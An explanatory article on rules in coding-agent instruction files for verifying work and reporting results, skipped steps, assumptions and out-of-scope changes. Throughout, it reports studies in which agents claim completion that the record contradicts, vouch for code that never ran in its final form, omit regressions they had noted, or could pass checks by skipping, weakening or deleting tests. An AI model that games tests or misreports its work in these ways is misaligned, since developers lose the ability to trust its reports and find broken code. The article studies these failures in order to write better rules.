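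The prompt is more awkward still on assumptions. Where details are missing, the agent should make reasonable assumptions and deliver working code. Yet the instructions for reporting a code change don't ask it to list those assumptions. They do ask for steps the user can take to verify the work if the agent couldn't do something, which is a disclosure rule of sorts. So the project's rule about assumptions fills a gap that the harness's own instructions help create. (OpenAI wrote this version for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the prompts for later models may differ.)

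In principle, the harness's instructions should take priority in such conflicts. Bolin gives the order of priority for messages as system, developer, user and assistant, and AGENTS.md enters with the user role. The Codex change also ranks direct instructions in the prompt above anything in AGENTS.md. In practice, the two instructions can be compatible, because "default" allows exceptions and a project's explicit list is a good reason for one. Relying on the model to interpret them that way every time would be risky.

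On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a stricter rule to Claude Code's system prompt: "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." The 57-word sample report that followed the shop's six-line block would have fit. A report on a migration with a dozen skipped steps would not, unless the model treated the list demanded by CLAUDE.md as detail the task required. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but wider tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It was investigating coding quality, and its account includes no measurement of whether reports left more out during those four days.

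The episode also shows that a project's reporting rule can end up with new competing instructions overnight, even if nobody edits the repository. For rules that need more weight, Anthropic offers a launch option, `--append-system-prompt`, which adds text to the system prompt. It has to be passed at every launch, so it suits scripts better than everyday use. It is easier to write the exception into the rule: "Include this list even when the report is otherwise short."

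### Repositories with two instruction files

Many projects have both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Since version 2.1.277, released on 18 September 2026, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly, but by default it does so only when there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any folder above it. The developer's personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` doesn't prevent Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md.

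Suppose the shop keeps its reporting rules in AGENTS.md and also has an old CLAUDE.md with a few build commands. Codex loads the reporting rules, but Claude Code finds CLAUDE.md, loads the build commands and ignores AGENTS.md. If two developers give the same task to the two agents, they get different kinds of reports and no error message. Deleting the old CLAUDE.md would fix this.

Claude Code also stops reading AGENTS.md for a developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md, for example with a note about their own test database. That developer's colleagues notice nothing because the file isn't shared.

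Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, measured how far such files differ. They examined 1,000 GitHub repositories, of which 231 had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They also looked at the instruction files of two other coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They then matched sections on the same topic across different formats in the same repository, and two people compared 386 randomly chosen pairs:

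| Relation between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible information | 198 | 51.3% |
| Divergent guidance | 62 | 16.1% |
| Contradictory guidance | 0 | 0% |

Two sections of guidance are divergent if an agent following one would behave differently from an agent following the other. They are contradictory only if one agent could not follow both. Dawarich, an open-source application for recording location history, is an example of divergence. Its AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires Biome. If an agent in that repository reports that the formatting check passed, the report could refer to either tool, depending on which file the agent loaded.

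The 16.1% probably overstates how often files conflict by mistake, because only 186 of the 386 pairs (48.2%) applied to the same part of the repository, and two components can reasonably have different rules. But Shanto and colleagues could compare only topics that appeared in both files. The figure therefore leaves out a more worrying case for reporting rules, in which AGENTS.md has a reporting section and CLAUDE.md doesn't. Even when the files have compatible information, as in 51.3% of pairs, an agent that loads only one of them misses whatever is only in the other.

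The usual remedy is to keep the shared rules in AGENTS.md and import that file into CLAUDE.md:

```md
@AGENTS.md

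## Claude Code only
- Use plan mode for changes under `payments/`.
```

When the session starts, Claude Code replaces the first line with the contents of AGENTS.md. If that line has backticks around `@AGENTS.md`, Claude Code treats it as ordinary text and imports nothing. A sentence such as "Read AGENTS.md first" also imports nothing, and the model may not open the file.

A project with nothing to add for Claude Code can make CLAUDE.md a symbolic link to AGENTS.md, which is a file that points to another file. This works on macOS and Linux. On Windows, Git by default turns the link into a one-line text file, so the clone has a CLAUDE.md without the instructions. The fallback won't help there, because it applies only when CLAUDE.md is missing.

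Developers can also change a setting so that Claude Code always reads both files, but it ignores this setting in a project's settings files, so a team can't turn it on for everyone by committing it to the repository. A team can share an import this way. To confirm that the import worked, a developer can run `/context` in a new session and look for CLAUDE.md in the list of memory files.

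## Rules that require tests before a claim of success

In Zarzycki's census, 49.7% of the repositories with an instruction file have a rule that a coding agent must verify its work before declaring it done. This is the most common specific subject for a rule, ahead of writing tests (48.2%) and the instruction files themselves (44.3%). The ranking is uncertain because the estimates come from a sample of 992 repositories and their confidence intervals overlap. About a quarter of popular, active projects have an instruction file, so roughly one in eight has a verification rule.

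### The parts of a verification rule

Almost anything satisfies "Make sure it works before you finish", even rereading the code. A more precise version for the online shop might read:

```md
Run `npm test` before you say the task is done. Every test must pass.
If one fails, fix the code and run the command again.
Report how many tests passed and how many failed.
```

A rule that requires tests before a claim of success specifies which command to run, when to run it, what counts as a pass, what to do about a failure and what goes in the report.

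Naming the test command is the least controversial part of these rules. *CDX-AG-003*, a rule in agent-sh's checker for instruction files, rejects the line "Be helpful and accurate." and accepts one that names two test commands to run before merging. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) says that tested commands give an agent "a concrete definition of done", and warns that a wrong command is worse than none. Most developers already seem to write concrete instructions. Zarzycki's models classed only 3.5% of directives as vague, although 40.5% of repositories have at least one vague directive.

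The other parts are less consistent, as three projects show: Apache DataFusion, a database query engine; Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs and has its own *AGENTS instructions*; and the JavaScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance* (Sera, 2026) describes the SDK's rule.

| Part | DataFusion | Airflow | OpenAI Agents SDK |
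| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | A formatter and a linter, plus the checks on a linked page | Two sets of automatic code checks, then the relevant tests | Six commands in a fixed order, ending with `pnpm test` |
| Moment | Before committing | Before pushing | Before marking work complete, if code, tests, examples or the build changed |
| Pass | No failed checks and no linter warnings | "confirm they pass" | Every command succeeds |
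| On failure | Fix the errors; do not commit | Fix failed code checks; if system dependencies are missing, run the tests in the project's own environment | Fix the problem and run everything again |
| Report | Not specified | Not specified | The failing output |

DataFusion's instruction file includes the rule "Do not commit code that fails any of those checks." Its linter command turns warnings into errors, so the agent doesn't have to judge which warnings matter. But the two commands in the file check only formatting and code quality. The agent sees the recommended test commands only if it opens a linked page.

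The rules in the bottom row are the weakest. The Agents SDK's requirement covers only failures. It comes from *Code Change Verification*, a separate set of instructions that the SDK's AGENTS.md requires the agent to use. Airflow supplies the text of the pull request, with places for a description, a related issue and a disclosure of AI use, but none for test results.

### What the AGENTS.md site and OpenAI ask for

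According to the AGENTS.md website, an agent will automatically run the testing commands in the file "if you list them." It will attempt the relevant checks and "fix failures before finishing the task". This describes how agents should behave, but the site doesn't control any harness. The description leaves the agent to decide which checks are relevant and doesn't mention what it should report.

*Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its cloud coding agent, included a stricter rule in the published system message for the agent's model, codex-1. If an AGENTS.md included programmatic checks, the model "MUST run all of them" and make its best effort to validate that they pass "AFTER all code changes have been made". This applied even to simple changes such as documentation. A project that listed `npm test` as its test command in AGENTS.md therefore didn't need a separate rule telling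 the agent to run it.

The message also required Codex to cite terminal output in its report where relevant, and OpenAI gave statements about test results as an example. A reader could then check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the output. Codex could still make the required best effort and fail, and OpenAI noted that a developer in a hurry could ask it to skip the tests.

OpenAI's developers later chose a narrower rule for the Agents SDK. According to Sera, work that affects only documentation is exempt, which keeps small changes quick. The exemption seems sensible, but it leaves the agent to decide whether a change could affect how the program behaves. Sera also found that the wording of the condition matters. A description that said only to run the "mandatory verification stack" didn't specify when to do so, so the actual description adds that the stack is for changes to runtime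 code, tests, or build and test behaviour.

### The Superpowers skill

Some developers use a ready-made rule instead of writing their own. Jesse Vincent's Superpowers is a collection of skills, which are small packages of instructions that a model can load when needed. Its *Verification Before Completion* skill has an "Iron Law": "NO COMPLETION CLAIMS WITHOUT FRESH VERIFICATION EVIDENCE", and calls claiming completion without verification "dishonesty, not efficiency".

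In *Verification Before Completion*, the Babysitter project's copy of the skill, the first step is to identify which command would prove what the agent wants to claim. This is more flexible than requiring a fixed command, because "the build succeeds" and "the bug is fixed" need different evidence. Vincent includes a checklist for different types of claim and warns against rationalisations such as "should work now". The drawback is that the agent chooses the evidence used to judge its own work.

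"Fresh" also needs a definition. Superpowers doesn't let an agent claim that a command passes unless it ran the command "in this message". But an agent can work for an hour in response to one request, and a test run near the start of that hour might seem to qualify even if dozens of edits followed.

A model can also miss a skill's full instructions. Sera explains that the harness first supplies only each skill's name and description, and the model loads the rest if it selects the skill. Vincent wrote in the description of his skill that it should be used when about to claim that work is complete, fixed or passing. An agent that writes "Done" without selecting the skill never sees the Iron Law. The Agents SDK repositories reduce this risk by requiring their verification skill by name in AGENTS.md, which the model receives from the start.

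### When the tests pass but the report misleads

Suppose the shop uses the three-line rule above. The agent changes the expiry check, runs `npm test` and sees all 214 tests pass. It then tidies the code, renaming a variable in one place but missing another. It reports, "I ran `npm test`: 214 passed, none failed." That is true of the earlier code, but the missed rename now crashes the discount page.

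*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found similar cases. In four of six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and declared the live service "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the agent had checked an older commit, and the new version hadn't started.

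Airflow's instructions leave the same gap. The agent runs the tests during a review before pushing, then rebases, which means reapplying its changes on top of the latest version of the main code. The instructions don't require it to run the tests again after the rebase. The project's servers run their own checks on the pull request, so the damage would probably be small, but a report based on the earlier run would describe the code as it was before the rebase.

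The shop can change its rule to "Run `npm test` after your last edit, and again if you edit or rebase." A later version of OpenAI's *code change verification* skill for the Python Agents SDK also makes the checks a final step, after review has finished and the changes are stable. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) used a stricter standard in repair experiments with two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. A pass counted only if it was tied to a digest of the final source code, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does.

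The rules also leave a gap when the agent runs only some of the tests. An agent that runs `npm test -- discounts` has arguably still run `npm test`, and "all tests passed" could refer to 18 tests or 214. In one of Gao's cases, Qwen fixed how Django, a web framework, sorted certain database records, and both requested test suites passed. But the edit had deleted a line that handled sorting through related records, which Django's existing tests for that feature would have caught.

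Large projects may not want agents to run the full test suite every time. The AGENTS.md in Codex's repository used to require the full suite before a pull request. It now has agents test the part they changed first, then run further tests if they changed shared code. A change by Rose (2025), in *AGENTS.md*, lets agents run individual tests freely but requires them to ask before running the complete suite. Running a subset is therefore often correct in large projects, and the rule should require agents to report which tests they ran. For a small change, "The 18 discount tests passed; I did not run the others" is a good report.

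### What counts as a pass

A test command can also finish without testing anything. In another of Gao's Django cases, Devstral used a name in the code without importing it. The test runner needed the same code to start, so it crashed before reaching either requested test. Devstral still reported the bug as fixed. Gao records such runs as "unknown" because the tests neither passed nor failed. When he temporarily restored the old code during startup, both tests ran and failed.

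Agents and scripts can report success just because they see no errors. Yang and colleagues' agent reported "All clean" based on filtered output from the style checker, but later validation found a formatting error. Gao also tested a helper program from Superpowers and found that if npm was missing, the program could report "all tests clean" without running either test. He created that situation deliberately, and it wouldn't arise with npm properly installed.

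Even the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, can be wrong. Gao found a case in Catch2, a C++ testing tool, where turning on more detailed reporting changed the exit code from failure to success for the same failing program. A rule should therefore require the agent to look for the number of tests that ran, and to treat a run that doesn't report this number as neither a pass nor a failure.

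Requiring every test to pass creates another problem, because an agent can meet the requirement by changing the tests. It could delete the failing discount test, mark it as skipped or make it accept the wrong answer. Few projects explicitly prohibit this. Of the 2,586 files in Zarzycki's census with rules on writing tests, 4.9% prohibit skipping, weakening or deleting tests. In another 3.1%, the model labelled the same subject as a requirement, perhaps because the rule was phrased as "keep existing tests", so the total is at most 8%. These are uncorrected labels from the weaker model and may miss prohibitions in other parts of a file. Even so, the prohibition seems rare, given that it takes only one sentence to write. More files (8.1%) prohibit trivial tests.

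### Tests that already fail or cannot run

If three of the shop's tests were failing before the agent started, it can satisfy "Every test must pass" only by repairing unrelated code, which is an out-of-scope change. Otherwise, it can never finish. The sample on the AGENTS.md website has the same problem because it includes the instruction to fix errors "until the whole suite is green".

The agent can avoid this by running the tests before its first edit. In one of Gao's cases, Devstral repaired the part of Django that watches for changed files. Both named tests passed, but an additional test of a thread's name failed. That test had also failed on the original code, so the edit hadn't caused the failure. Without that earlier run, a reader might reasonably have blamed the agent.

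A test that already failed in the baseline run may not reveal new damage to the code it covers, so the report should name that test instead of just saying "no new failures".

Some tests can't run in the agent's environment. Codex's repository warns agents that they work in a sandbox, a restricted environment without network access, and that some tests detect this and exit early. Test programs normally count a test that exits early without an error as passed, so the total may include tests that checked nothing. ObsessionDB's testing skill for its project rudel instead requires end-to-end tests to fail immediately if a required setting, such as a database address, is missing. This makes the problem visible, but an agent without the database will always see failures, so the rule also has to cover what the agent should do about them.

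One option is to give the agent a second way to run the tests. Airflow tells agents to switch to Breeze, its development environment, if a test fails because system dependencies are missing. If there is no alternative, the agent should say that the work is untested and avoid calling it done. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, records a case in which Codex CLI reported that its own tests had failed because a package was missing, but its message still counted as a claim of completion. The code failed the study's hidden test. A rule that only requires the agent to run the tests and report the result would have allowed that message.

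With these changes, the shop's rule might become:

```md
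## Before you say a task is done
1. Run `npm test` before your first edit and note any failures.
2. Run it again after your last edit. If you then edit or rebase, repeat this step.
3. A run counts only if the output shows how many tests ran.
4. If your change broke a test, fix the code and repeat step 2.
   Do not skip, weaken or delete a test to make it pass.
5. For a bug fix, add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.
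6. Report the exact command and how many tests passed, failed and were skipped.
   Name each failure and say whether it was there before you started.
7. If you could not run the tests, write "not tested" and why, not "done".
```

This is long for a rule about one command, and it requires at least two full test runs per task. A project with a slow test suite could name a smaller suite in steps 1 and 2, and a project with many small documentation changes could exempt those changes, as the Agents SDK does. Wording can't guarantee that the agent runs the command, so some projects also enforce the check with a hook.

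### Tests that miss the requirement

Step 5 addresses tests that pass whether or not the code works. The CLAUDE.md of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, requires agents to run each new test on the installed version of Bun and on the version they just built. If the test passes on the installed version, it is "NOT VALID". Vincent's skill has a similar check for tests of fixed bugs. This is a good requirement because a test that passes on the broken code can't show that the agent fixed anything.

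Passing tests still don't show that the agent did what the user asked. Suppose the shop is in New York and a discount code should work until the end of its expiry date. The agent compares dates in UTC, the international time standard, and adds a test with the clock set to noon in New York on the expiry date. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. But in winter, the UTC date changes at 7 p.m. New York time, so the shop rejects the discount code for the last five hours of the day. The agent has followed all seven steps, and its report says the bug is fixed and 215 tests passed.

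Gao found a case in Django where a test passed even though Qwen had not fixed the problem. The task was to make an output object's `flush` command work, so that a program could force waiting text to appear at once. Qwen instead made the object flush every time the program wrote to it, and the `flush` command itself still didn't work. The project's test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and checked whether any flush had occurred. The test failed on the old code but passed on Qwen's because the writes had triggered a flush. Qwen's change also caused an error with outputs that accepted text but had no `flush` command, which had worked before.

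This was the project's own test, so forbidding the agent to write its own tests would not have helped. The test also failed before Devstral's correct repair and passed after it, just as it had with Qwen's, so its results alone couldn't show which repair was correct. Other checks could, including one of Gao's that cleared the record of earlier flushes before calling `flush`. Devstral's repair passed that check and Qwen's failed it.

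Yang and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary use. A developer wanted the same database indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. After two tests comparing the indexes passed, the agent announced "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before checking its indexes, and the tests didn't cover that case.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps that the researcher could check. The study also confirmed 13 overclaims across its four agents by comparing claims of completion with hidden test results. The two counts cover different sets of runs, so they don't give a rate, but at least one of the 13 overclaims came from Codex CLI. Getting an agent to run tests may be easier than getting it to report success accurately.

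Checking the finished program can catch some of these errors. Another Bun skill tells agents to build the program and run the changed feature themselves, without using the test command. Sera describes a skill that has Codex compare each example program's output with what its source code is meant to do, because a successful exit code is not enough. Both approaches check more of the program's behaviour, but the agent still has to understand what that behaviour should be. An agent that misunderstood the expiry date would run the discount page at noon and conclude that it works.

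Wording can't close that gap, but the shop can make it easier to spot by requiring the report to describe what each new test checks. Reading "Accepts the code at noon on its expiry date" gives the developer a chance to ask about the evening, which "215 tests passed" does not.

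## Rules that require skipped steps and assumptions to be listed

The last line of the shop's testing rule requires the agent to write "not tested" if it could not run the tests. A fuller disclosure rule covers the rest of the task too, requiring the agent to list the steps it did not complete, the checks it did not run, the assumptions it made and the obstacles it met, with a reason for each.

### What the rules ask for

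A rule that requires agents to report skipped steps can be a single line. In *What AGENTS.md Gives Coding Agents That README Files Do Not*, Muppalla suggests "Run the relevant checks or explain why they were not run." A pull request by kevinmessiaen (2026) to Giskard, an open-source tool for testing AI systems, requires more evidence. It adds a "verification gate" to one of the project's skills. Before an agent calls a branch ready to merge, it has to show the end of the code checker's output and the test summary. The gate also includes the instruction "If any step was skipped or failed, state it explicitly."

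*Report Verification Honestly*, a rule that developers can copy into their own files, requires agents to mark skipped checks as not run and name the remaining risk. Its example of a bad report is "Tests pass." The good example names the style check that passed and adds "Did not run rendered-doc checks."

The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* covers obstacles with the line "If you cannot follow a rule, stop and say which one." The foundation, which oversees Airflow and DataFusion, hasn't adopted the draft as guidance, and most of it concerns publishing and licences. Obstacles need their own entry because an agent often works around them. If the shop's agent can't install the right version of the database and uses an older one, it hasn't skipped a step, but its tests ran on different software from the shop's.

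Assumptions are harder to define, since any edit relies on many of them. Eisele (2026), in *What Should Go in an AGENTS.md File?*, limits the rule to assumptions that "affect behavior". For the shop, this would include the time zone chosen for expiry dates but not the assumption that JavaScript is installed. Eisele prefers that the agent ask when requirements are unclear. This is better if someone is there to answer, because by the time an assumption appears in a final report, the agent has already built on it.

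An agent can also make a choice without treating it as an assumption. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, give the example of an agent that installs an outside library for handling passwords and doesn't mention it. The project then depends on code that nobody chose or reviewed. Their study protocol describes an experiment to test whether a disclosure instruction makes agents' lists of new libraries more complete and more accurate. It measures completeness and accuracy separately, because a list can name only libraries the agent added and still omit half of them.

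### Why the report should include "none"

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from agents' reports. Agents worked on 37 real software problems in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. A language model wrote 4,799 questions from facts in the session records, then tried to answer them. It scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The agents scored 93.6% when questioned in copies of their sessions.

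The agents could have supplied most of the missing information if asked, but a developer has to know what to ask. One agent working on Django found that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of a normal logout, but its reports didn't convey this. Some questions covered details that few developers would care about, but the gap was still 36 points among the questions that two models both judged relevant to supervising the work.

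A developer can't infer much from a step's absence either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that across 5,851 real sessions, an agent's report referred to about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are sensible, since developers rarely need a list of every file the agent opened, but they mean that the agent may well have completed a step missing from its report. The share was also no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a report that mentions few actions isn't a warning sign.

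The "none" line in the shop's first block of rules helps here because an agent that skipped a step has to admit it or write something false. In the terms used for OverclaimBench, a false "none" turns an omission into an overclaim, which is worse behaviour but easier to catch.

A serious objection to this is that an unfounded "none" can be worse than silence, because the reader stops looking. The Apache Software Foundation warns that an agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message "has not checked anything" and has only made the record look considered.

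A reporting rule should accept "none" only where the agent can confirm it from its own record. An agent can check its past commands to see whether it ran the style check. It can't confirm that way that none of its code resembles somebody else's, so there it should write "not checked". A sample report from Plannotator, a review tool for coding agents, uses "None identified" for open questions and risks. That wording suits risks, because the agent may have missed one, but it would be too weak for skipped steps, which the agent can check in its record.

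### Writing down the expected steps

An agent can only be wrong about skipping a step if the project has said what the steps are. Suppose the shop wants each order to record which discount code the customer used. This needs a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The shop's AGENTS.md has five steps for such changes:

```md
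## Changing the database
1. Write the migration.
2. Write a script that undoes it.
3. Run the migration on the copy of last month's orders.
4. Run the undo script on that copy.
5. Run `npm test`.
```

The agent writes both scripts and runs the tests, which use a small database of invented orders. It can't connect to the copy of last month's orders because the password has expired, so it skips steps 3 and 4. A free-form report might read:

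> Orders now record the discount code the customer used. I added the migration and a script to undo it, and all 214 tests pass.

Every word of this is true. A developer who remembers all five steps might notice that two are missing, but they might also assume that the agent ran the scripts and kept the report short. A structured report leaves less room for that:

| Step | Status | Result or reason |
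| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Write the migration | Done | `migrations/041_order_code.sql` |
| 2. Write the undo script | Done | `migrations/041_undo.sql` |
| 3. Run the migration on the copy | Not done | The password for the copy has expired |
| 4. Run the undo script on the copy | Not done | Needs step 3 |
| 5. Run `npm test` | Done | 214 passed, none failed |

> Assumption: orders placed before this change have a blank code.
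> Other obstacles: none.

The developer now knows that neither script has touched a real order and that a new password would unblock both steps. They can also object to the blank codes before the migration reaches the live shop.

The agent did its task of recording discount codes, so without the five steps in AGENTS.md, nobody could have called a report of "Skipped steps: none" false. The written steps make that report plainly wrong, because the log contains no successful connection to the copy.

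Written steps also let other people count what agents leave out. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications from visual designs, the instructions tell the agent to study three descriptions of each page before writing it and then to audit the page against them. The audit was absent from 73.0% of sessions, and 44.5% had no record of the agent opening a screenshot. If the instructions had only asked for a faithful copy of the design, these omissions would have counted as differences in working style. Agents can skip a step even when it is written down, which is the best reason to ask about it afterwards.

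### What each entry needs

A report that says only "some checks were skipped" would satisfy many disclosure rules without helping the reader. Xu and colleagues had two people examine 195 facts that readers had failed to recover, and more than half of the gap came from things the reports mentioned in too little detail. One report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but didn't identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one tested.

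In a follow-up, the researchers added a bare mention of the missing fact to 99 reports, and readers' scores didn't change. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by about 19 points over the bare mention. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the evidence. The result still supports asking for a reason and a result with each entry.

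Yang and colleagues suggest that when an agent reports a task as complete, it should state which version the claim applies to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. They rewrite the report on the plugin that hung after its agent had said it should start normally. Their report begins, "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." A disclosure rule would require another sentence saying that the agent had not started the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues also recommend listing pending checks separately from established results in long tasks that an agent resumes from its own notes.

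Xu and colleagues also tested whether asking for particular contents helps. They kept the original reports, added different kinds of summary, and asked about facts that a reader couldn't have worked out from the originals:

| Added summary | Score on the missing facts | Median length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7% | – |
| Ordinary progress summary | 3.1% | 1,573 |
| Summary in a fixed format | 28.1% | 3,184 |
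| Summary of commonly omitted matters, short | 11.0% | 1,461 |
| Summary of commonly omitted matters, long | 60.2% | 5,694 |

The reports commonly omitted failures, facts about the task, progress and the state of the environment. Asking for a general summary achieved almost nothing, which is a good argument for naming what the report must contain, but length clearly matters too. In another test, Xu and colleagues had a model with the full record rewrite the reports at about their original length. General rewrites and rewrites that prioritised these four subjects both improved scores by about eight points, with no detectable difference between them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reviewing the record before writing, and a list of headings is one way to make an agent do that.

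### Length and boilerplate

The fixed-format summaries were twice as long as the ordinary ones, and a developer who reads twenty reports a day will notice the extra length. People also learn to skip a list that is almost always "none", so they may miss a report that does list a skipped step or an assumption.

The usual remedy is to report only the exceptions. For the migration, the agent could write "Steps 3 and 4 were not done because the password for the copy has expired. All other steps were done." The second sentence is necessary because without it the reader can't tell whether an unmentioned step was finished or forgotten. This report needs no table and is hardly longer than the free-form version.

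Reports on small tasks can be even shorter. Plannotator's sample covers a one-file fix in six short lines, including the tests and the "None identified" entry. *Coding Agents*, from the same collection as *Report Verification Honestly*, says a report should cover what did not run and what risk remains, and warns against "long implementation diaries". *Report Verification Honestly* recommends summarising the command and its result, and including only as much detail about a failure as the next person needs.

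Boilerplate is harder to prevent, because an agent can produce "none" without looking. It helps to drop any heading that has never had a useful entry and to spot-check some of the others. A shorter block for the shop might be:

```md
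## In the final report
- Name each required step you did not complete, and why.
  Then write "All other steps done", if that is true.
- List an assumption if I might have chosen differently.
- List anything that blocked you, even if you found a way around it.
- Before you write "none", look back at the commands you ran.
  If they cannot settle it, write "not checked".
```

### How far to believe an admission

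A developer who receives such lists has to decide which reports to check first. *AgentSWE* provides some evidence on this. It audited 61 final reports by five models working in Codex, comparing each report with the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. A report counted as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, so an honest account of the agent's own testing was not marked unsupported even if the program later failed other tests.

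| What the report said | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research program was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the judge had scored both of the program's test cases 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

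If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine landing in the first row would be about 1.6%, so the difference is probably real, at least for these models and tasks. But 21 reports are too few to establish that admissions are always sound. Even if the record contradicted 13% of such reports, a sample of 21 would contain no contradicted reports about one time in twenty. Only two of the 21 came from tasks where the agent improved an existing program. The other 19 came from tasks where it built one from scratch.

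The result is also partly due to how the comparison was made. A report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could turn out false, and the audit looked for contradictions, so an agent could admit one gap, leave out three others and still count as accurate. Because these agents decided for themselves what to admit, the audit can't show whether a rule would make the other 40 reports more honest or just add a false "none" to nine of them. It does support checking reports that say "done" before those that say "partly done" when there isn't time to check both.

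### Gaps the agent did not notice

A disclosure rule can only get an agent to report what it knows, but sometimes it knows a lot. In another of the nine contradicted reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had changed a program to raise its average score on a set of office tasks. Its notes recorded four tasks that got worse in the version it delivered, including a meeting summary that fell from 97 points to 0, but its final report left out all four. A rule requiring agents to report known regressions would have had a good chance of working here, since the agent had already listed them.

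In the proof review in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with one wrong step. In some runs, the model approved it and said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. A rule that requires unchecked steps to be listed may help less here, because an agent could write "Unchecked steps: none" without knowing that this was wrong.

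Asking the agent for evidence might help more than asking it to list gaps. If the rule had required the agent to copy out the justification given for each step, the entry for the faulty step would have been empty. But the model had already restated that step correctly, so it might also have supplied the missing justification.

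## Rules about changes outside the task

Agents also make out-of-scope changes, which are edits that nobody requested and the task didn't need, such as renaming a variable in a file the agent happened to open. Unlike a skipped test, these edits appear in the diff, so a developer who reads every line will see them. But developers may miss them in a long diff, or be unable to tell whether the fix depends on them.

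### Prohibit, ask or report

Instruction files often fail to distinguish three rules: do not make out-of-scope changes, ask before making them, and report any you made. The difference matters most when a fix involves shared code. Suppose the shop's discount check calls `isPast` in `lib/dates.js`. The function treats a date as over from its first minute, so discount codes fail on their last day. The code that handles gift cards calls the same function.

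If AGENTS.md forbids edits outside `discounts/`, the agent has to work around `isPast`. Discount codes will then work, but gift cards will still expire a day early, and the shop will have two pieces of date code that disagree. If AGENTS.md requires the agent to ask, it stops to find out whether gift cards should also last until the end of the day. Only the shop can answer that, but the task waits until somebody does. If AGENTS.md only requires a report, the agent can correct `isPast` and mention gift cards at the end. Nobody waits, but the developer has to review a change to gift cards that they never requested. (Strictly, correcting `isPast` may not be out of scope, since it is one way to fix the bug. The developer still needs to know about it.)

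A prohibition suits edits that no task needs. The Apache Groovy programming language project forbids agents to reformat code outside the lines their change touches, because "Drive-by reformatting hides real changes in review". Disclosure would be a poor substitute, because a reviewer who knows that 300 lines changed only in their spacing still has to find the four with other changes. The "Stay on task" rule in Chromium's *Gemini-CLI Specific Directives* forbids agents to deal with code health issues or TODOs (notes about future work) unless the task requires it. The exception is important because a TODO may describe the bug the agent is fixing.

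A rule to ask first suits changes that are hard to undo or that affect other people's code. Apache Airflow's "Ask first" list covers large refactors across packages, new dependencies with broad impact, and destructive changes to data. Eisele requires the agent to stop and ask if a task expands into a refactor or redesign. Apache Groovy requires separate confirmation for every state-changing action, including each write to a tracked file. It does this for security reasons, but a developer who approves thirty such requests in an afternoon will probably stop reading them.

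Requiring the agent to report changes outside the task works well for small side effects and for agents that run unattended. Eisele's template, for example, forbids changing public contracts (the interfaces that other software relies on) "without calling it out". A reporting rule alone permits any change the agent reports, so it works best as a backup to a prohibition.

It's hard to say how common scope rules are. In Zarzycki's census, 5.1% of the 1,345 files with rules on pull request descriptions require something about the pull request's scope or size, and 10.2% of the 401 files with rules on code review have a requirement about scope. These labels are again uncorrected, and they leave out scope rules elsewhere in a file, where most of the examples above appear.

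### The "surgical changes" guidelines

The best-known scope rules began with a complaint by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also led AI at Tesla. On 26 January 2026, he posted notes on several weeks of coding with Claude. According to the text that bigwheels (2026) quoted on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that models sometimes change or remove code and comments they don't understand, "even if it is orthogonal to the task at hand".

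The next day, the developer Forrest Chang published a 65-line CLAUDE.md based on the post. Agentpedia's *karpathy claude code skills guide* (2026) lists 226,645 stars for the file's repository at the end of October. Karpathy did not write or endorse the file.

Its section "Surgical Changes" begins, "Touch only what you must. Clean up only your own mess." Agents must not improve neighbouring code, comments or formatting. They should remove imports, variables and functions that their own edits made unused. If they notice unrelated dead code (code that nothing uses), they should mention it, but they should not delete dead code that was already there unless asked.

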